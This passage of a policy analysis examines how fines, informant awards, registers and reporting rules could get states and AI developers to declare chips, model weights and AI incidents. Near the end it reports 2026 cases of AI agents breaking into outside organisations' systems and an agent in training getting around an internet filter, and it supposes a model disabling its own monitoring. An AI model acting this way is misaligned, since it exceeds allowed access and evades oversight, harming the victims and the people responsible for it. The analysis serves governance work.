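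If it declares only 7,000 chips, it can account for every hour they ran and still have 26 million chip-hours on the hidden ones, enough for three such runs. The register can also be wrong about the declared chips, so Scher and Thiergart suggest having a verifier repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They expect this to be difficult because few such data centres exist.

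### Paying informants about smuggled chips

Hidden chips need people to install, power and repair them, and those people could report the chips. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would pay informants who report violations of export law. An informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would run the programme.

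The possible awards are large because BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. A shipment of 3,000 H100s is worth about $75 million, so the fine could reach $150 million, which would bring an award of $15 million to $45 million.

BIS needs the information. IAPS says smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China over about two years. In June 2025, Grunewald reported that a single BIS officer was responsible for inspections and investigations across Southeast Asia and Australasia. Insiders do come forward without an American award. For example, an anonymous tip led to three arrests in Singapore in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. Some of the award money would therefore go to people who would have reported anyway.

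The bill would also give BIS 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and BIS would then have to open an investigation. Foreigners could claim awards, and anyone could report anonymously, although BIS could require a name before it paid. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in an American court to get the job back with double the lost pay, but this may be of little use to someone working abroad, such as a technician at a Malaysian reseller.

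The biggest difficulty is collecting the fines. Many smugglers seem to be small foreign resellers with no presence in the United States. If a reseller owes $150 million but BIS can collect only $2 million, the informant gets between $200,000 and $600,000, perhaps too little for someone who may never work in the industry again. Grunewald replies that many of the companies involved, including large server makers, have American assets. The awards would then work best against large firms with a lot to lose, which also have the most reason to keep their employees loyal.

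Some details of the Senate's text could weaken the programme:

- It says that BIS "may" pay an award, whereas the law behind the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme says that the agency shall.
- It bars awards for some of the people best placed to know, including employees of firms that do compliance work or internal audits for the violator. They can still qualify in some cases, such as when 120 days have passed since they raised the problem internally.
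- It has no rule against paying someone who took part in the smuggling, which will be hard to defend if one of them collects $20 million.

The programme may also start slowly. IAPS and Grunewald both argue that existing fines, which IAPS puts at a median of $29 million a year since 2011, could pay to set it up. But under the text that passed the Senate, only fines from cases that depend on an informant go into the programme's fund, so BIS would have to use its ordinary budget until the first such fine was paid. BIS could also spend spare money in the fund on general enforcement. IAPS had warned against this because an agency that keeps the fines has a reason to seek unjust ones. The bill reduces that incentive somewhat by sending whatever is left at the end of each year to the Treasury.

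Grunewald mentions an alternative that doesn't depend on the agency's willingness to act. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue people who defraud the government and keep part of what they recover. About 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022 came from such cases. Congress could allow similar lawsuits over smuggled chips. However, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that private lawsuits under the False Claims Act were unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

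The House has shown little opposition to the bill but has been slow to act. Its Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House received the Senate's version on May 21 and held it at the desk without sending it to a committee, and Congress Docket, a website that follows bills, lists no later step. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) does not include the bill in its December 1 list of chip measures for the defence bill, nor is it among the three measures that Eastland described two days later. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

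The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, suggests that information alone may not bring quick results. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and officials visited a site in June 2025. The department did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until November 23, 2026. Megaspeed says it follows the law, and the Justice Department is still leading a criminal investigation. An informant in a case like this could have waited more than two years without knowing whether there would be a fine to share.

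Even if it passes, the bill will cover only violations of export law. An employee who reported undeclared chips inside the United States would get nothing, because no federal law requires their owner to declare them.

### Declarations under proposed agreements

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would have to declare their chips to each other. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight published proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. Seven include a register of where chips are, and five would require reports on how owners use the chips. Six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to visit a site they suspect.

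Four of the proposals set numerical limits on computing power. The table's conversions to H100s assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | Smallest amount of hardware to license or monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | about 100 H100s |
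| Aguirre | 10^27 | about 1,000 H100s |

All three hardware limits are far below 10,000 H100s, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Below that size, the agreements would depend mostly on what their members chose to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." They can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s when a state is actively hiding its chips. A site with 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

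The proposals mostly rely on controls and offer little to a state that declares its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the proposed measures into 34 categories, such as export controls, cameras and satellite surveillance. None of these is a tax, a deposit, a payment for declared chips or a duty to insure them. Their comparison left out papers that propose only one measure, so proposals for a chip tax or a buyback may exist elsewhere.

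A state that joined would still benefit, because it could carry on with permitted work on its declared chips and would gain from the limits on other members. Three of the proposals would also control exports of AI chips, so members might get chips that outsiders couldn't. But these benefits come with membership and don't grow with each chip declared. A state that declares 90% of its chips gets the same access as one that declares them all, as long as nobody finds the rest, so only the fear of discovery gives it a reason to declare the last 10%.

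An agreement could change this by letting each member country buy new chips in proportion to the old ones it had shown to inspectors. A country that hid chips could then buy fewer new ones. It couldn't easily acquire more chips just to declare them, because the agreement would already control new production. But the rule would favour the countries that already have the most chips, so others might refuse to join.

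Another benefit Scher and Thiergart consider is exempting data centres with few AI chips from monitoring. This would save inspectors a lot of work and spare small owners the burden of being monitored. But it would also reward owners for underreporting their chips, which is the lie inspectors are worst at catching. Scher and Thiergart also worry that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so an agreement might have to monitor fairly small sites.

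For a state, disclosure also means telling a rival where its most valuable computers are, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. The size of the penalty is uncertain too, which makes it hard for a state to weigh the risk of hiding its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops when inspectors detect a violation and doesn't cover what should happen next.

Koopmanschap and Barten do find one reason for optimism. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, members would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search grows with every month that manufacturers sell chips without reliably recording the buyers. A government that expects to want such an agreement later therefore has a reason to start a register, or a deposit, well before an agreement is ready to sign.

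## Laws and company practice: getting firms to declare model weights

Model weights are harder to register than chips, because nobody outside the developer has a record of how many models or copies exist.

A regulator would want to know which trained models a developer has, including any that only its staff use. It would also want to know who holds copies, how they protect them, and whether anyone has stolen one. A developer can usually answer all of this except the question about theft, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

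### Taxes, payments and fingerprints

Without a visible purchase, the state could collect a deposit on a copy of the weights only when the developer declared it, so the deposit would just give the developer another reason not to declare it. A tax on each copy has the same problem.

A payment per model would encourage firms to train trivial models, which anyone can do on a laptop in minutes, just as a payment per copy would encourage them to make more copies. The government could instead pay only for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so nobody would train such a model to collect $10 million. But a developer can make a hundred variants of the finished model by training it a little further, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The government would therefore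 have to pay per original training run, and it still wouldn't learn about the variants, one of which might lack safeguards against misuse.

A developer could also file a digital fingerprint of each model on the day its training ended, without revealing anything about the model. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Inspectors could later confirm that the model they were testing was the one on file. Police who found an exact copy on a thief's computer could tell whose it was, but the thief could prevent this by rounding the weights slightly.

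The fingerprint proves that one file existed but reveals nothing about other files. A developer with ten models can file seven fingerprints, just as the firm with 10,000 chips declared 7,000. It could also file a hundred fingerprints for slightly different versions of one model. The register would be more useful to an employee who suspected that a model was undeclared, since they could compute its fingerprint and check whether it was on file.

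The laws use training compute to decide which models count, which causes errors. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and later developers could match it without crossing the threshold. The threshold can also cover too much, since an abandoned training run may use a lot of compute without leaving a model worth declaring. Training records also would not reveal a stolen copy, because a thief does no training.

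ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. That definition would fit the danger better, but the regulator can test a model's capabilities only if it knows the model exists.

### What the law asks for

California comes closest to asking about models the public never sees. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. Kodama and Chen note that these summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The developer must also publish how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and the state can fine it if it doesn't protect them as described.

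The duty to send summaries covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that trained a very powerful model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing would not have to send one. ARI's blueprint would close this gap by covering developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, regardless of revenue.

In the EU, developers must write technical documentation for each general-purpose model and give it to the AI Office on request, according to European Commission guidance. They must also notify the Commission of the most capable models. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

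| What a regulator would want to know | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which models exist | No full list; summaries of risk from internal use | Notification of the most capable models, with an exception for research before release |
| Who holds copies | No list to file | No list to file |
| How developers protect the weights | Published description, which binds the developer | Security goal under the code of practice, covering outside thieves, insiders and models that copy themselves out |
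| Whether anyone has stolen them | Report only if death or injury follows | Report within five days under the code |

Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's rules apply inside a laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament say this leaves Europeans unprotected, but the Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). On either reading, the regulator may never learn of an internal model that causes no trouble outside the firm.

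### The Commission's information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some requests concerned copyright and training data. Others asked about safety and security, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists their subjects:

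- how developers stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model;
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a model developer that receives one "shall supply the information requested" and risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for some AI systems, a firm may ignore a simple request.

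The Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had answered by early November. She still did not have a full picture, so on November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred at each company and which models had caused them (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

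The wording of the Commission's questions matters because an answer is incomplete only if it omits something the Commission asked for. Suppose a developer has a public model, a stronger model that only its researchers use, a version of the stronger model without safeguards, and a copy of the weights on a contractor's servers. If asked how it protects its models, the developer can describe its encryption and access rules truthfully and in full without mentioning the last three. In California, its summary has to cover the version without safeguards only if the developer assessed that version's risks. The developer could file all of these documents without contradicting itself or stating anything false.

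The Commission could narrow this gap by requiring a developer to list every model trained with more than 10^25 operations that anyone in the firm had run in the past three months, with the location of every copy. A developer that left one out would have given an incomplete answer and could be fined. However, the request has to be necessary for checking compliance with the act, and a developer would probably argue that the act does not cover research models.

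The Commission would still need some way to discover an omission. A regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the Commission order access to a model for testing and set the technical terms, but officials can demand access only to a model they have heard of. Only about 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety before the new powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter, several research and campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, among other things (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may help more than extra staff would, because the employees who run an internal model know that it exists.

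### Benefits for showing models early

Governments have also tried rewarding firms for openness. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, test new models before and after release. In return, the institute would suggest ways to make the models safer (SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). Free testing by government experts has some value to a developer about to release a model, but it gives the developer little reason to disclose a model it never plans to release.

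Early testing can also be costly for the developer. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, a developer that shows the government a model early risks losing months of sales for reasons it can't predict, and free testing is unlikely to make up for that.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, looked for better incentives in seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care. The regimes combined rewards with penalties. Fewer firms complied where the regulator's capacity, the security standards, the checks or the enforcement were weak. The study then sketched four approaches for AI.

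| Approach | Does the developer register its models? | Main reason to take part | Likelihood of compliance, as the study rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | Yes | Penalties, suspension and public exposure | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Not among the listed steps | Federal contracts | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Yes | Reputation | Medium-low |
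| Self-regulation with government help | No | Intelligence about threats, test attacks on the firm's defences, staff vetting | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about whether firms would adopt good security, which is easier to inspect than whether a list of models is complete.

Federal contracts give a developer a strong incentive to declare models it wants to sell to the government, but not models it keeps for internal use. Security help is a better incentive for declaring internal models, because a developer has good reason to fear that a foreign state will steal its most advanced weights. If government experts tested the defences only of systems that held registered models, the developer would benefit from each additional model it registered. Most of the other benefits, like those of the proposed chip agreements, don't grow with each disclosure.

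Governments could also give firms more legal protection the more they disclose, but the main proposals are cautious about this. Under ARI's blueprint, developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their own research, including the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. The government could not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and developers that corrected their own honest mistakes would be protected, but complying would give no immunity from lawsuits. Confidentiality reduces what developers lose by disclosing, while the remaining liability gives them a reason to be careful. Broader immunity would bring in more reports, but it would also let a developer escape liability for harm by describing the danger in advance.

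OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Developers would submit every frontier model to CAISI for evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Khan treats the missing veto as a weakness of OpenAI's plan. It probably is one for safety, but it helps disclosure, because a developer loses less by showing a model to an agency that can't block its release.

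Khan also points out that OpenAI's plan lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public reports, an exemption that could cover almost anything. She suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator so that someone can check it for completeness. The regulator would see what the developer had cut, but not a model the developer had never mentioned.

### A list that thieves would want

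Developers can object that thieves could use a government list of models to choose what to steal. A single register of every major developer's models, with the location of each copy and the defences around it, would be a better target than any one company's files.

The added risk of theft could easily outweigh the fines. If a model is worth $1 billion to its developer, and listing it raises the chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point, listing it costs the developer $1 million on average. As calculated earlier, a $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of discovery deters a developer from hiding a model only if listing it costs less than about $111,000.

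The objection is much stronger against lists that include locations and security arrangements than against lists that only show which companies have models. A foreign intelligence service already knows which companies have valuable models, so learning that one of them has another is of limited use to it. A regulator could hold only the fingerprints and the number of copies, and have inspectors read the rest on the developer's premises. A thief who broke into that register couldn't match the fingerprints to anything unless he already had the files.

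### Evaluators inside the firm

Someone working inside a developer may notice a model that isn't on any list. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

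The pledges could raise the detection probability p considerably. Suppose an undeclared model has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would bring a $1 million fine. The developer declares it only if doing so costs less than about $53,000. If evaluators have a separate 25% chance of noticing the model and always tell the regulator, p rises to about 29% and the cost limit to about $404,000. The limit is about $203,000 if they can report only half of what they notice, and stays at about $53,000 if they can report nothing.

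Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out its pledge. On October 15 it announced that six people from METR had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic also encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to a TechCrunch story relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's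 permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and training data. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo's access is especially weak for finding undeclared models, because OpenAI chooses which unreleased models Apollo sees.

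Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators, who are less likely to learn of a hidden model if staff tell them less. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

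The reported terms cover what evaluators may publish, but they don't include a duty to tell a government anything or a clear right to do so in confidence, so officials will mostly learn what the public learns. At Anthropic, what evaluators publish could be enough to expose an undeclared model, since a model's existence doesn't obviously fall under any of the reported grounds for redaction. At OpenAI, an unreleased model might well count as confidential, and Apollo could then say only how the redaction affected its conclusions.

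A government may be able to compel an evaluator to say more. The US Federal Trade Commission has included METR in its investigation of AI companies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). If regulators regularly demanded evaluators' notes, developers would have reason to show evaluators less or stop inviting them. A law that required developers to use evaluators, and specified in advance what evaluators must report, would avoid part of this problem because developers could no longer turn them away.

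The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. The Gujarat experiment with factory auditors suggests that letting developers choose and pay their evaluators is a mistake. ARI proposes passing developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much an evaluator can earn from any one developer, and eventually having the government assign one of the two evaluators for each type of risk.

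The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for less than employee-level access. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer hiding a model could meet that commitment by hiring an auditor to examine only the models it had already announced.

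## Case reports: getting firms to report AI incidents

An AI incident may last only a few hours, whereas a hidden model's file remains, so an inspector who misses it this year may find it next year. Regulators therefore need developers to report incidents quickly and to describe their own mistakes candidly. American pilots have done this for 50 years under a system that protects them, while companies hit by cyberattacks have often kept quiet.

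### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

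The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who used it. Few did, because pilots and controllers distrusted an agency that could also punish them. A year later the FAA arranged for reports to go to the space agency NASA, which can't fine anyone, and the number of reports rose about tenfold (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). An earlier FAA scheme for near-collisions had collapsed after the agency withdrew its promise of immunity. Pilots seem to have wanted both immunity and a recipient they trusted, although the main pilots' organisations' endorsement of the NASA version must also have helped.

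Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude. The pilot sends NASA a form with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy, and an analyst deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. If the FAA later hears about the mistake from a controller, the pilot can produce the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it imposes no fine or suspension if:

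- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

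A pilot who files a report gains protection in case somebody else reports the same event. The FAA can't learn from the report who made the mistake, so the disclosure cost c is close to zero.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the month's 8,846 reports, and NASA issued 36 safety alerts. People clearly use the system, but these numbers don't measure how many mistakes they leave out. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency doesn't verify the reports.

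The immunity limits enforcement, and in 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

Defenders of the system replied that only about 3% of reports concerned matters the FAA could punish. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the agency, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA about them within the allowed 45 days. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures.

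Under the compromise that followed, NASA continued to protect reporters' identities, but the FAA narrowed the immunity. One person's report had protected everybody involved in an incident. Since 1979 each person has had to file separately, which gives both pilots in a cockpit a reason to report. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer, a cloud provider or a customer only if that party filed its own report.

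AI developers would have less reason than pilots to use such a system. Controllers and crew members see many of a pilot's mistakes, while a developer may be the only one who sees what happens on its servers. A pilot also reports as an individual, without needing an employer's permission.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Cyberattacks are a closer precedent, because the company decides whether to disclose them and often holds the only evidence. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks from between 2010 and 2015 on 156 publicly traded American companies. They took the attacks from two databases and checked when the company and outsiders had each learned of them.

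In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases outsiders discovered the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. The companies treated the other 86 attacks as immaterial.

| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then discovered by others |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average fall in share value over three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
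| Average fall in share value over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

Companies seem to have withheld the more serious attacks. Investors may also have punished companies for hiding attacks, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were. But Amir and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured severity by the kind of data taken, the number of records stolen and the source of the breach.

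They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a manager discloses an attack. If a company says nothing, investors mark its shares down slightly in case it is hiding an attack. The markdown equals the chance of a hidden attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager who cares about the share price will therefore disclose an attack that does less damage than the markdown and withhold one that does more.

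The attacks that companies disclosed reduced their value by 0.72% on average. If the damage from those attacks was spread evenly between zero and the most a manager would disclose, that maximum is 1.44%, twice the average. The attacks that companies withheld reduced their value by 3.56% on average, and 1.44% is 40% of that. On this estimate, managers disclose when investors already think there is a 40% chance that an attack has happened.

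The calculation assumes that the withheld attacks that outsiders discovered were typical of those that stayed hidden. If part of the 3.56% was a punishment for concealment, the true figure is above 40%.

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that fear of lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosure, is probably why companies don't disclose attacks. The companies usually say that the attacks were immaterial. Those that withheld attacks also had fewer financial analysts following them, so they were less likely to be found out.

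These figures imply that only a very large fine would make a company disclose a serious attack. A 3.56% fall in value would cost a $10 billion company $356 million. If outsiders had a 20% chance of discovering the attack, the fine for hiding it would have to be about $1.4 billion to make disclosure worthwhile. The fine could be smaller if part of the fall was a punishment for concealment.

A clear legal duty to report may help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade their own companies' shares while withholding news of cyberattacks, but did so less where state law clearly required a report than where they could decide for themselves whether an attack was serious enough. The study covers trading rather than reporting, but it suggests that managers behave better when the law leaves them less discretion. The AI laws leave developers considerable discretion, for example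 in deciding whether a model's deception has "materially" increased a catastrophic risk.

### Deadlines, and when they start

The deadlines in the table come from Kodama and Chen and from the text of the New York act, as published by the State Senate.

| Rules | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
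| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

All three deadlines start running only when the developer knows something about the incident, which again rewards developers that don't look for incidents. New York's "reasonably believe" is harder to evade than California's "discovering", because the state can argue that an alarm or an employee's message was enough to start the deadline. A regulator could make either rule easier to enforce by requiring each report to state when an employee or an automated system first flagged the event.

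Short deadlines can produce poor reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that a developer may not have found the cause of an incident when its report is due (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The EU's code largely addresses this problem by requiring reports in stages. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events.

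None of the three sets of rules gives developers a fixed discount on fines for reporting promptly, like the one the Environmental Protection Agency gives polluters. In California, a developer that reports on time avoids a fine for failing to report. But the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, and the incident report may be the best evidence that it did. In the EU, the Commission has to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted, so an early report may reduce the fine, but a developer can't know by how much.

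California does make disclosure less damaging to firms by keeping reports confidential. The public can't obtain them through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and will have to rely on an annual summary. The first summary is due January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state will share the reports with legislators and the governor, but may first remove what companies call trade secrets. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the copy of the statute on the legal website Counsel Stack.

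### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' computers or went beyond what their developers had allowed.

| Incident | When it happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests | Tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on July 30 |
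| An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June 18 | The Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days later |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models | July 11–13 | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20; OpenAI and two outside groups published reports on August 26 |
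| An OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | September 20 | OpenAI stopped the training run and had reported the incident by September 25 |

Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in in September, according to Reuters. Google confirmed its own incident only after the press reported it. Similarly, the retailer Target confirmed a theft of card data in 2013 only after customers and card companies had revealed it.

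The Medicare case has the longest delay of those with exact dates, but the 84 days alone don't show whether OpenAI would have missed a legal deadline. California's 15-day deadline, for example, runs from discovery. If a developer took 80 days to notice an intrusion and four to report it, it would be on time, and the remedy would be better monitoring. If it noticed on the first day, it would be 69 days late, and the remedy would be a larger fine or making disclosure less burdensome.

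Hugging Face announced the attack on it four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so a shorter reporting deadline would not have brought the news any sooner. Victims also need a way to report incidents to the regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public as well as from developers.

California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may not cover any of these events, but the EU's code makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt.

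Official inquiries have so far mostly gathered facts. Nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for a count of their incidents.

### Why the known cases don't reveal the hidden share

Counting how many of these incidents the developers revealed themselves does not give a reporting rate, because the count leaves out every incident that the developer withheld and nobody else found. In the cyberattack study, outsiders discovered 47 attacks that companies had withheld, but the number they missed depends on how likely they were to find each one.

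| Assumed chance that outsiders find a withheld attack | Withheld attacks in total | Never found | Share of all disclosed and withheld attacks that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 47 | 20% |
| 20% | 235 | 188 | 50% |
| 5% | 940 | 893 | 82% |

All three rows are consistent with 143 disclosed attacks and 47 discovered ones. The record for AI is much shorter, and it is skewed toward incidents that outsiders could notice. Every incident in the table of 2026 cases reached a computer outside the developer. If a model disabled its own monitoring on the developer's servers, no outsider would have the chance to notice, so we can infer almost nothing from the known cases about how often this happens.

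As with cartels, an increase in reports would be hard to interpret, and for AI incidents it could also mean that developers are monitoring their models better.

A regulator could estimate what share of incidents a developer leaves unreported if two groups looked for incidents separately. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year. Evaluators working inside the company find 10 without seeing the developer's list, and 6 of those are on it. This suggests the developer reports about 60% of its incidents and had about 67 in all. But if the evaluators rely on the same alarms as the developer, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimated total will be too low.

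### What the fines can achieve

As shown earlier, a firm that is offered no payment reports an incident only if the disclosure cost is at most pf/(1 − p). The table applies this condition to California's maximum fine of $1 million and to the EU's fine of 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Chance that others discover the incident | Highest disclosure cost at which a $1 million fine works | Highest disclosure cost at which a $600 million fine works |
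|---|---|---|
| 5% | $53,000 | $32 million |
| 20% | $250,000 | $150 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $600 million |

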